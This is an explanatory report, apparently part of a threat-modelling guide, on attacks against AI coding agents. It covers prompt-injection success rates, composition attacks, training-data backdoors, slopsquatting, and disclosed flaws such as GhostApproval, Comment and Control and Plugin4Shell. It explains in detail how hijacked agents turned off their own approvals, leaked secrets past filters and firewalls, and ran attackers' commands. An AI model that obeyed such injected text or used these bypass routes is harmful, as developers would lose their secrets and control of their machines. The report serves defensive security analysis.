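The privilege escalation payloads included creating scheduled tasks, adding user accounts and misusing the mechanisms that grant administrator rights. Their success rate ranged from 17 of 38 in one Python project to 33 of 38 in three other projects. The researchers counted a payload as successful if its command ran, whether or not it gained any rights. One payload, for example, only overwrote the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine with the same contents, to check that the agent could change it. Under STRIDE, nearly every successful attack in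 the experiment was still an elevation of privilege, because an outsider's text caused a command to run with the developer's rights. The ATT&CK category covers only attempts to gain rights beyond those.

The wording of the payload affected success far more than the developer's request did. The researchers tested 20 of the collection payloads. Between 15 and 19 still worked when the request changed, but at most one worked without the claim that the action was compulsory. A real attacker could try several wordings and keep the most effective one, which the researchers did not do.

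The editors' settings raised the attack success rates, because both products were set to approve every command automatically and had no list of forbidden commands. The results therefore suit an attack tree in which the developer has turned approvals off. For developers who keep approvals on, the tree should keep approval as a separate leaf.

Requiring approval for terminal commands covers only one route of attack. In another 314 tests, the payload contained instructions for the agent to write the harmful command into the project's main program, and 277 of the resulting projects (88.2%) contained the command. A developer who later runs the program also runs the attacker's command, without being asked to approve it.

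### Injection rates for 2026 models

AIShellJack's success rates are now out of date. In *MOSAIC*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested payloads in the same style on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running five different models. Only 11 of 505 attempts (2.18%) succeeded. Payloads in five more general styles of injection succeeded 4 times in 505.

The fall from 84% to 2% reflects differences between the tests as well as progress in the models. Wu and colleagues used a different product, different attack goals and the agent's default settings instead of automatic approval. They conclude that current agents have largely learned to reject explicit malicious instructions. The model developers' tests support this for known attacks, but not for an attacker who keeps improving the attack text.

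Developers publish the results of such tests in system cards, which accompany new models. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5-Codex ignored 98% of injections during coding tasks. Some of these attacks only tried to stop the task or make the model print a set phrase, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model resists theft or hostile commands. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 resisted direct injection well but failed more often when the attack came through tools or outside content. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

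Anthropic's cards give more detail on repeated attempts. Its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and applied them to 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and the control of a computer's screen. Anthropic reports these chances that at least one attack succeeds:

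| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

In coding scenarios alone, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.3% after 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2% across all scenarios, and most others were between 24% and 53%. A project that lets each programmer choose a model should therefore base its attack tree on the permitted model most vulnerable to these attacks, at least where text from outsiders may reach any of the permitted models.

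The name Fable 5.1 can mislead here, because Gray Swan measured a service made of two models and a filter. Anthropic's safety filters sometimes pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and did so in roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on the benchmark. The success rate was about the same whether or not this happened.

### An attacker who improves the text

The same card contains a much harder test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against the newer models, with 200 attempts at each.

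The last column below applies the worked example's formula for repeated attempts, here 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, to the average success rate *p* and scales the result to 40 scenarios.

| Model (with extended reasoning) | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
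| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |

Gray Swan's fixed coding attacks almost never succeeded against Fable 5.1, but Shade eventually succeeded in more than three-quarters of scenarios. Although the two tests used different attackers, scenarios and numbers of attempts, the gap is too large to use the fixed-attack rate as an estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed. Fable 5.1 also did better than Opus 5 against the fixed attacks but worse against Shade.

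The last column is relevant to the worked example, where ten independent attempts raised the pipeline branch's probability from 0.05 to about 0.22. In Shade's results, attacks succeeded often in some scenarios and never in others, so the independence formula overstates how much repeated attempts help an attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older result that supports this. One strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and 100 attempts in 63%. Independent attempts would have given 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

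Anthropic calls Shade's conditions deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually does not know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with each attempt. But Shade practised on older models, while a real attacker can often buy access to the current one. Anthropic also ran the test with probes, filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. With them, Shade succeeded in 2.05% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and broke 18 scenarios.

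Results from different cards are hard to compare, even for the same company and the same kind of task. VentureBeat reported a 0% attack success rate in 200 coding attempts for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) quotes 0.41% from the June card, with 200 attempts per scenario, but the figure in the September card is 9.70%. A stronger attacker, different scenarios or a changed set-up could explain the rise. An analyst who put June's figure into an attack tree would have been wrong by a factor of more than 20 within three months, even though the model had not changed.

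Each leaf value should therefore come with a description of the attacker. For one attempt by an opponent like Shade, Fable 5.1's value would be 0.0926, which puts the root of the worked example at about 3.3%. For an opponent with 200 attempts, the share of broken scenarios (31 in 40) is the better guide, and it raises the root to about 23%. Cutting the chance that the pipeline job can publish from 0.5 to 0.05 would lower that to about 6%, so there is still a case for restricting the job even under a very pessimistic estimate of the model's resistance to attack.

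### Payloads that wait in configuration files

All these rates measure what an agent does during one task. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates the agent's action from the harm. It assumes a fairly careful developer who watches the agent and refuses obviously destructive commands.

The attack has two stages. First, the developer asks the agent to configure a project or the editor, and the agent follows an online guide that the attacker has written or altered, which leads it to add a command to a configuration file. The developer expected a change to that file, so the edit attracts little attention. In the second stage, the developer builds the project or starts some other routine job, and the editor runs the command in the background, then runs it again each time the developer repeats the job.

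Liu and colleagues planted payloads in all nine combinations of agent and editor they tested. The attack executed arbitrary commands in every agent except Cursor. In their user study, more than half of the participants left configuration tasks to an agent. These results show that the attack is possible in many products, but they do not give a success rate for a leaf of an attack tree.

The attack does change the tree's shape. The worked example has no branch in which an agent plants something on the developer's laptop and the harm comes days later. The analyst can add one under the same root:

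- Through a configuration file (all of these, in order)
  - Outside text enters the editor agent's context
  - The model follows it and changes the file
  - The developer accepts the change
  - A routine job runs the planted command
  - The developer's own account can publish

This persistence branch avoids code review if the file stays on the laptop. With the example's values and a routine job that is certain to run, its probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.025, compared with 0.01 for the original editor branch. The two branches share their first two steps, so they are not independent.

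Delay also complicates recovery, because the command stays in place after the developer closes the agent or deletes the malicious guide. If the developer commits the configuration file, the command may also run in the build pipeline and on the machines of colleagues who have never used the agent. The data flow diagram should therefore show the configuration files as a data store, with one arrow from the agent that writes them and another to the program that executes them.

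### Harmless commands that combine

An approval prompt covers one command at a time. The main experiment in *MOSAIC* (July 2026) used sequences of commands that each look like ordinary development work and do harm only in combination.

In one example, an attacker places a malicious hook in a project. Hooks are scripts that Git, the program that records a project's history, runs automatically at certain moments, and many legitimate projects use them. The project's setup guide includes a command that changes where Git looks for hooks. If the agent runs it, the malicious hook runs when the agent later saves its work with Git, even though neither command contains anything suspicious.

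Wu and colleagues describe the link formally. Let *P*ᵢ be everything that command *i* writes to the machine's shared state, such as files, settings and environment variables. Let *Q*ⱼ be everything that a later command *j* reads or acts on. Command *j* depends on command *i* if *i* comes first and the two sets overlap:

*i* < *j* and *P*ᵢ ∩ *Q*ⱼ ≠ ∅

A sequence of commands is a composition attack if each command's visible effect fits the developer's task, but the commands together give the attacker a capability outside that task that none of them gives alone.

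To find such sequences, the researchers collected 30,180 records of known flaws and attack techniques. They reduced these to 454 that revealed a usable behaviour of command-line tools, then used them to build 101 attacks of two to four linked steps. They ran each attack on every combination of five agents and five models, for a total of 2,525 trials. A trial succeeded only if the agent carried out the linked steps and a harmless marker proved the final effect had occurred.

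The attacks succeeded in 96.59% of trials. The success rate fell from 99.05% for two steps to 95.20% for four, and was at least 95% for every agent and model. Most failures occurred because the agent finished the task another way, not because it noticed the danger.

That figure is best read as evidence that current agents offer almost no resistance once a workable attack sequence is in place. It does not measure an arbitrary attacker's chance of success, because the experiment included only sequences that had passed several checks, and the agent was already working with material that the attacker controlled. A developer who followed the same setup guide by hand could be caught by the same attack.

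An analyst therefore cannot judge a branch of the attack tree safe by assessing each leaf separately. Changing a Git setting and saving work would each pass as harmless, but they achieve the attacker's goal when a SAND node joins them in sequence. A safeguard has to examine what one step leaves behind for the next or limit what the final step can do, regardless of what led to it, and an approval prompt on each leaf does neither.

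The leaf "the model follows hostile text" also becomes ambiguous. An outsider wrote the setup guide and the agent follows it, but a model trained to reject hostile instructions is unlikely to reject instructions that look ordinary. The analyst needs separate leaves for explicit malicious instructions, where the 2026 success rates are often low, and for ordinary-looking guidance, where they may be close to 1.

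### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning requires no outside text in the agent's context. The attacker publishes code in the hope that a language model developer will train on it. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021) poisoned code-completion models to make them suggest insecure choices, such as a weak encryption mode or an outdated security protocol. They could also target a particular project or developer while leaving everyone else's suggestions largely unchanged.

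Filtering the training data for dangerous code may not be enough. In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), Aghakhani and colleagues left the suspicious part of the code out of the poisoned examples, and the model still learned to suggest the complete version. A huge training set doesn't necessarily dilute the poison either. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the number of documents needed to plant a convincing flaw in code could be different.

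A software project cannot stop this attack by blocking outsiders' text, but it can still defend against it at the last steps, through code review and scanning. Both can check for weak encryption in the same way whether it came from poisoned data, an injected instruction or an ordinary mistake.

### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of these names, uploads malicious code under it and waits for someone to install it.

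Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples with 16 models for *We Have a Package for You!*, a study presented at the USENIX Security conference. The average share of recommended packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented package names.

An attacker has to register an invented package name before the victim requests it, so names that recur are the most useful. In ten repeats of each prompt that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never reappeared. An attacker can query a popular model, collect the names that recur and register only those.

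The models in that study are now old. *Importing Phantoms* (2025), by Krishna and colleagues, found that models that scored higher on a common coding test tended to invent fewer packages, and that the rate also depended on the programming language and the task. Newer models may therefore invent fewer packages, but neither study gives a rate for the agents developers use in late 2026.

When an agent tries to install a package whose name the model invented, it can notice that the installation has failed and correct the name, which a model that only suggests code cannot do. Once an attacker has registered the name, however, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no warning. This branch of the attack tree therefore requires three steps in order: the attacker registers a name that the model tends to invent, the model recommends it, and the developer or agent installs the package. The rate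 at which models invent names helps estimate the likelihood of the second step only. A project can block the third step by letting its agents install packages only from an approved list.

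## Flaws disclosed in shipped products

Researchers use laboratory attacks to estimate how often a model follows hostile text. Each flaw disclosed in a shipped product identifies a step in an attack tree that the product allowed when users could reasonably expect it to block that step.

Researchers usually report a flaw privately to the vendor and publish it later, often after a fix. Many flaws get a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score reflects how easy an attack is and how much damage it could do, but not how often anyone attempts it. Flaws known mainly because attackers used them, such as Clinejection, differ in that they provide evidence of actual attacks.

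### An assistant that could turn off its own approvals

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot could write files in a project open in VS Code without asking the developer. One of those files held the project's settings, including an experimental one that could turn off every confirmation. The post *GitHub Copilot*, on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how an attacker could exploit this by putting instructions in a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue. Copilot followed the instructions, changed the setting and then ran the attacker's commands with the developer's rights. The attack only required the developer to use Copilot on material containing the instructions.

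Embrace The Red reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it already knew of the problem, then fixed it in August as CVE-2025-53773. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had reported it too, and the researcher Ari Marzouk appears to have found it in parallel.

MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the flaw's CVE entry, scores it 7.8 (High). The entry lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. Embrace The Red demonstrated the attack in VS Code, so a team that checks its software only against the products named in CVE records could have missed this flaw.

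Under STRIDE, the attack starts as tampering with a data store and ends as elevation of privilege. It also adds a branch to the worked example's attack tree:

- Through the editor's settings (all of these, in order): 0.05
  - Outside text enters the editor agent's context: 0.5
  - The model follows it: 0.2
  - The agent turns off approvals: 1
  - The attacker's command runs: 1
  - The developer's own account can publish: 0.5

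The original editor branch had a probability of 0.01. The new one avoids both the approval and the code review, so its probability is 0.05, the same as the pipeline branch's.

Embrace The Red found that Copilot could also write the file that defines a project's automated tasks and could add MCP servers, so protecting one setting would not have been enough. If a developer uses several agents, one might change another's permissions. In November 2025, Marzouk announced in a post collected by Intruder, a security company, that he had bypassed the August fix and that Microsoft had issued another fix, under CVE-2025-64660. An analyst should therefore list every file the agent can write that a program later treats as a permission or a command.

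### Old editor features with a new user

Marzouk then looked for similar chains in other products. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that he had found more than 30 flaws in six months, 24 of which had CVE numbers. He named them IDEsaster, after the integrated development environment (IDE), a code editor with built-in tools. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline.

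The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate software features, letting an attacker steal data or run commands. Marzouk was most surprised that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested". According to Resilient Cyber, a podcast that interviewed him, the flaws come from the base editor that several AI products share, which would explain why one chain could work in many of them. Each vendor had to fix its own product, so there is no single version number after which all users are safe.

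These chains combine tampering, information disclosure and elevation of privilege. An analyst who draws the editor and its agent as a single process, as the worked example does, can easily miss them. An editor feature that reacts to a changed file may be harmless when only the developer changes files, but an outsider can reach it through the agent. Drawing the editor separately adds one process and at least one data flow, which together add at least nine candidate threats under STRIDE per element. In the attack tree, the editor feature becomes a leaf after "the model follows it".

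### Approving one file and changing another

A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another file, so a program that writes to the link changes the other file. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes how six coding assistants mishandled such links.

The attacker prepares a project in which what looks like a settings file is a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's machine. The project's setup instructions tell the agent to edit the settings. If the developer downloads the project and asks the agent to follow the instructions, the agent may add the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine. If the machine accepts remote logins, the attacker can then log in without a password. Wiz also changed a file of commands that run whenever the developer opens a terminal, an attack that works even if the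 machine doesn't accept remote logins.

The products failed in different ways:

| Product | What the developer saw | Vendor's response by 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the change | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the change | Acknowledged the report; no fix |
| Augment | No request for approval | Acknowledged the report; no fix |
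| Cursor | A request that named only the link | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | A request that named only the link | Fixed in version 1.19.6 |
| Claude Code | A request that named only the link | Rejected the report; later versions show a warning |

Better models would not necessarily have helped. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the real file, but a fault in the harness meant the approval request still showed the link's name.

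Anthropic considered the attack outside its threat model because the user had agreed to trust the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that people cannot give informed consent to a change if the request names the wrong file. Wiz has the stronger argument. Claude Code asks about individual edits because trust in a folder does not settle whether each edit is safe, so the request has to name the file that will change.

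Wiz and Anthropic also disagree about when the tool began warning users about such links. Wiz found the warning in versions from 2.1.173 onward. Anthropic said in July that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz submitted its report, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected.

GhostApproval involves spoofing, because the link looks like a project file, and tampering, because the edit changes a file outside the project. The outsider's new access to the machine is elevation of privilege. Augment also read a file of test credentials through a link and showed the contents in the chat, which is information disclosure. Repudiation is also possible, because a log that records only the displayed name will show that the developer approved a harmless edit.

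In the attack tree, these flaws affect the leaf "the action runs without effective approval". Its value is 1 for Amazon Q, Windsurf and Augment, which changed the file before anyone could object. It is close to 1 for the other three, because even a developer who reads every request carefully has no reason to refuse this one.

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI continue to trust a project after its configuration changes. An attacker could wait for a developer to trust a harmless version, then add a hostile MCP server. In Codex, the project's configuration can also affect the sandbox and the approval policy. Codex already computes a fingerprint of the configuration, so Mindgard suggests withdrawing trust whenever the fingerprint changes.

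Adversa AI found a related problem, which it calls TrustFall, in four command-line agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. As in VS Code, trusting a folder lets the agent start an MCP server defined there. In Claude Code, the server runs outside any sandbox with the developer's full privileges, even if the model never calls a tool. The trust prompt never appears in unattended pipeline runs.

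### Plugins that did not match their pinned version

Coding agents can install plugins from online marketplaces. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one exact Git commit to stop the plugin's owner from replacing reviewed code with something malicious. On 17 September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not enforce these pins.

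The agents requested the pinned version but did not check what they had received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report a clean installation. In a variant of the flaw, Gemini CLI fetched the right version but could then install another. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the remedy as a single check that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

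Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had no fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Marketplaces could block some forms of the attack but not all, because the agent performs the installation.

AIR describes the attack as "zero-click", but it has two preconditions. The attacker must control the repository of a plugin the victim uses. The victim must also have automatic updates turned on, as Sakis (2026) points out in *Plugin4Shell*. Without automatic updates, the attacker has to wait for an installation or a manual update. The malicious plugin then runs with the developer's rights.

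This is tampering with the data flow from the marketplace to the agent. It belongs in the worked example's extension branch, where the developer had a 0.5 chance of installing the bad version before its removal. A working pin would bring that leaf close to 0. Automatic updates with no check would raise it towards 1, doubling the branch from 0.005 to 0.01.

### Issues and pull requests in a job that holds secrets

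In build pipelines, outsiders often supply text directly to an agent. On 15 April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control", a pun on the "command and control" servers attackers use to direct hijacked machines. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's post, which covers three agents that run on GitHub Actions. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped extend the attack beyond the first agent.

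All three attacks used GitHub both to deliver the instructions and to return the stolen secrets:

| Agent | Where the attacker put the text | Where the secrets appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | A comment on the pull request, or the job's log |
| Gemini CLI Action | The title and comments of an issue | A public comment on the issue |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | A hidden part of an issue | A file in the agent's own pull request |

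The stolen secrets included keys for the model services and GitHub access tokens. The first two attacks required a workflow that gave secrets to a job started by an outsider. GitHub prevents this by default for pull requests from forks. The Copilot attack required someone at the project to assign the issue to the agent, but that person would have seen only a harmless request because GitHub's website hid the instructions. Restricting who may start an agent therefore gives limited protection if outsiders can still write the text it processes.

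GitHub had added three safeguards around Copilot, and Guan got past each one. A filter removed secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands, but other processes in the same job still held them. A scanner looked for secrets in outgoing changes, but it recognised only their usual format. A firewall limited network access, but it had to allow connections to GitHub, where the attacker could collect the secrets.

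Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command used in the attack, revised its documentation and paid Guan $100. It said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objected that other commands could read the same secrets and recommended allowing only listed tools instead. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it, paid $500 and described the exposure as an architectural limitation that it was working to reduce.

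Under STRIDE, this is information disclosure made possible by elevation of privilege, because a stranger uses the agent's access to read secrets. The attack tree needs a SAND node with four steps: the text reaches the agent, the model follows it, the agent can read a secret, and the agent can put that secret where the attacker will see it.

The worked example's most effective control, moving the publishing token to another job, covers only part of this attack. The agent usually needs a model key and a repository token, so those secrets remain exposed. A stolen repository token with write access could also let the attacker change the project's code, which is another path to the root of the worked example's attack tree.

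### The vendors' own workflows

In August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented more pipeline attacks at the Black Hat conference. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, the research tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their vendors' own GitHub repositories. Other organisations could be exposed in the same way because the vendors shipped similar default settings to their users.

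Two of the flaws already had CVE records. CVE-2026-12537 affected unattended runs of Gemini CLI. An attacker could place a malicious configuration file in the project. The program that starts the agent's sandbox processed this file before the sandbox existed, so the attacker's command ran directly on the host. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) credits Meged and Devansh Batham and gives the flaw the maximum severity score, 10.0. Google fixed it in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub action. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) dates Google's advisory to 24 April, two months before the CVE record, and notes that the update changed how unattended runs decide whether to trust a folder.

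Under STRIDE, this would be tampering with a configuration file, followed by elevation of privilege. It removes the model from the attack tree's pipeline branch. If an outsider's file reaches the job with probability 0.5 and the job can publish with probability 0.5, the branch has a value of 0.25, compared with 0.05 when a model must also follow hostile text. The value would be much lower for pull requests from forks under GitHub's default settings.

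CVE-2026-54316 was the last in a chain of flaws in Claude Code. Meged first found that the agent could run a Git command without approval and that one of the command's options would start another program. After Anthropic removed that route, he used a file-reading command that Claude Code approved automatically but did not confine to the project. Anthropic initially considered this outside its threat model, but the command could read the job's secrets. A reporting feature published the results until Anthropic closed that route as well.

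Meged then needed another way to get the secrets out. Claude Code could fetch pages from certain pre-approved websites without asking the user, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish models. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) explains that the approval covered every page on the site, including an attacker's. The site counted the agent's requests as downloads, so the agent could encode a secret in its choice of pages and the attacker could recover it from the public counts. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163.

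The flaw covered by CVE-2026-54316 is information disclosure. It helps an attacker only if hostile text enters the context, the model follows it, and the agent can read something valuable. Each of Anthropic's patches blocked one leaf of the attack tree, and Meged found another under the same OR node. The potential harm was still serious. Anthropic found, in an analysis quoted by SecurityBrief US, that the exposure could reach the job's repository token and any secrets supplied to the workflow.

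In OpenAI's workflow, Meged attacked a handover between two agents that worked in the same folder. One classified incoming issues, and the other had a GitHub token and applied labels. The workflow checked the classification, but the first agent could leave an instruction file in the folder, which the second agent would load as trusted guidance. This is tampering with a shared data store, followed by elevation of privilege. OpenAI split the work into separate jobs with separate copies of the project.

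### Four forms of privilege escalation

These disclosures involve many products but only a few ways of gaining rights.

A plugin, an MCP server or an agent starts with all the rights of the developer or job that launched it. AIR notes that a malicious plugin therefore has nothing left to escalate. The attacker gains those rights as soon as the code runs, and the operating system treats the code as a program the developer started. Launching the component with fewer rights would limit the damage even if the attack succeeded.

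An agent with limited rights can change a file that controls what it or another program may do. Copilot's approval setting is the clearest case. The instruction file in OpenAI's workflow had a similar effect, but it let one agent change the behaviour of a second agent with more rights.

**Approval that does not bind the action.** An approval binds an action if the program checks, at the moment it acts, that the action matches what someone approved. Several products lacked this check:

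| What someone approved | What the product then allowed |
|---|---|
| An edit to a named project file | A change to a different file (GhostApproval) |
| One exact version of a plugin | The installation of other code (Plugin4Shell) |
| A project folder in its current state | Settings that someone added later (Mindgard) |
| A well-known website | Requests to an attacker's pages on that site (CVE-2026-54316) |

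More frequent approval requests would not solve this, because the developer would be answering the wrong question more often.

Comment and Control is another example of the confused deputy problem. The attack needed no conventional software bug, since the agents were supposed to process issues and pull requests, including text written by outsiders. It gained its privileges because the agents did this work in the same job that held the secrets.

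The four forms often occur together. In the Copilot attack, a writable setting let the attack turn off approvals, and the attacker's command then ran with the developer's rights. Fixing either weakness would have reduced the harm, but removing unneeded rights is usually the better fix because other attacks may depend on them too.

### What a STRIDE table would have listed

Embrace The Red writes that flaws like Copilot's "should be easily caught during threat modeling". The worked example gives this view some support, since its table already lists an agent that alters its own settings. A STRIDE table would have listed other disclosed flaws only if the analyst had drawn the right element in the diagram, and some of those entries would have looked unimportant without the rest of the attack chain.

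| Disclosure | Likely STRIDE entry | What else the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773 | Tampering with settings | The link from the changed setting to the next command |
| IDEsaster | Tampering with project files | The editor as a separate process, and a chain through its features |
| GhostApproval | Tampering with the developer's files | A data store for files outside the project |
| Plugin4Shell | Tampering with a plugin on its way to the agent | The marketplace and its data flow |
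| Comment and Control | Disclosure of the job's secrets | The flow of outsiders' text into the same job |
| CVE-2026-12537 | Tampering with a configuration file | The program that starts the sandbox as a separate process |
| CVE-2026-54316 | Disclosure through web requests | A chain from injected text to a secret to an approved website |

An analyst would miss GhostApproval, Plugin4Shell and CVE-2026-12537 mainly by leaving an element out of the diagram. Once the diagram includes that element, the standard STRIDE chart prompts the analyst to consider tampering. The analyst still has to check whether the product enforces its safeguard. For example, if a marketplace pins every plugin, the analyst has to check that the agent installs the pinned version.

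CVE-2026-54316 shows most clearly why an attack tree is also necessary. Reading a file and fetching a page from a well-known site each look like normal work on their own, as do the linked commands in *MOSAIC*. Anthropic at first dismissed the file-reading flaw.

An attack is easy to categorise once you know how it works, so the table cannot show how many of these flaws a team would have found beforehand.

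### Possibility and frequency

A disclosure proves that an attack was possible against particular versions under particular conditions, but doesn't show how often attackers try it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation for CVE-2025-53773, CVE-2026-12537 or CVE-2026-54316. But it made each assessment within about a day of publication, so these entries are weak evidence about what happened later.

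A flaw can be severe but unlikely to be exploited. CVE-2026-12537 has the maximum severity score, yet Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-12537* gives it 0.001 under the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) reports that the flaw is not in CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been used in attacks. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) gives the Copilot flaw an EPSS score of about 0.026 and reports that Microsoft considered exploitation "less likely".

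Neither kind of score can serve as a leaf value. EPSS estimates whether anyone will exploit the flaw anywhere, while a leaf in the worked example needs the chance that a step succeeds once someone attacks this project. Severity scores, like DREAD totals, aren't probabilities, and they depend on who does the scoring and how:

| Flaw | Scores |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12537 | 10.0 under CVSS version 4 and 7.8 under version 3, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) |
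| CVE-2026-54316 | 6.0 in the CVE record, 5.3 from Red Hat and 9.1 from Wiz |

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) assumes that the attack is complex and requires a user to take part. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* calls the same flaw critical. A team that fixes only flaws rated 7 or higher would treat this one as urgent or ignore it, depending on which database they used.

The number of disclosures is also a poor guide to which product is safest. Claude Code appears in four of the seven disclosures in the STRIDE comparison, but it is widely used and many researchers examine it. A little-known editor might have no CVE records because nobody has examined it. Vendors also differ in what they accept as a flaw. Amazon and Cursor issued CVE numbers for GhostApproval, while Anthropic rejected the report, so a CVE count would make Anthropic's product look better on this point.

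The researchers and companies that found these flaws have interests of their own. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers from Plugin4Shell, and Wiz sells software that detects GhostApproval. Wiz also belongs to Google, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes, and Google makes one of the six products tested. Marzouk works for Microsoft, whose Copilot was among the products in which he found flaws. These interests are a reason to treat claims about severity and novelty with caution. They cast less doubt on whether the flaws exist, because vendors confirmed many by fixing them.

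One disclosure does measure how often a flaw exposes secrets. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, summarises a search of public GitHub projects by the security company Apiiro in early November 2026. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the agent saves the command in a local settings file, including any password or key in it. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file, of which 1,122 (1.1%) contained what appeared to be a real secret. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. Apiiro did not try any of them, but one organisation it notified confirmed that its key still worked.

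InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets, but Reed's figures are more consistent because 1,379 secrets in those files plus 1,160 found elsewhere equal the reported total of 2,539.

This is information disclosure from a data store, and it needs no prompt injection. The 1.1% applies only to published settings files, so it doesn't estimate the risk for all Claude Code users. In an attack tree, the figure could be a rough starting value for the leaf "the published settings file contains a secret". A project can replace that value with a definite answer by searching its own files and their history.

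## Attacks on the software supply chain that took place

An incident, unlike a disclosed flaw, shows a path that an attacker followed. The most detailed accounts usually come from the affected organisations, which have the logs but also reasons to play down the damage.

### Amazon Q: an intruder's instructions in a release

In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its coding assistant that contained instructions added by an intruder. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to a GitHub token with inappropriate rights in the extension's build configuration. The intruder used the token to commit code to the public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

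The code ran when the extension started. RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, a copy of the CVE record, says that the intruder designed it to call Amazon's command-line assistant. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the embedded commands were meant to delete the developer's files and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped the call to the assistant, and AWS found that the code had changed nothing in customers' environments.

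In the worked example, the root of the attack tree was "the attacker's code reaches a published release". This attack achieved that, although it did no known damage. A tree for the damage would need two more steps, in which the code calls the assistant and the assistant obeys. The call failed, so the incident provides no evidence about whether the assistant would have obeyed.

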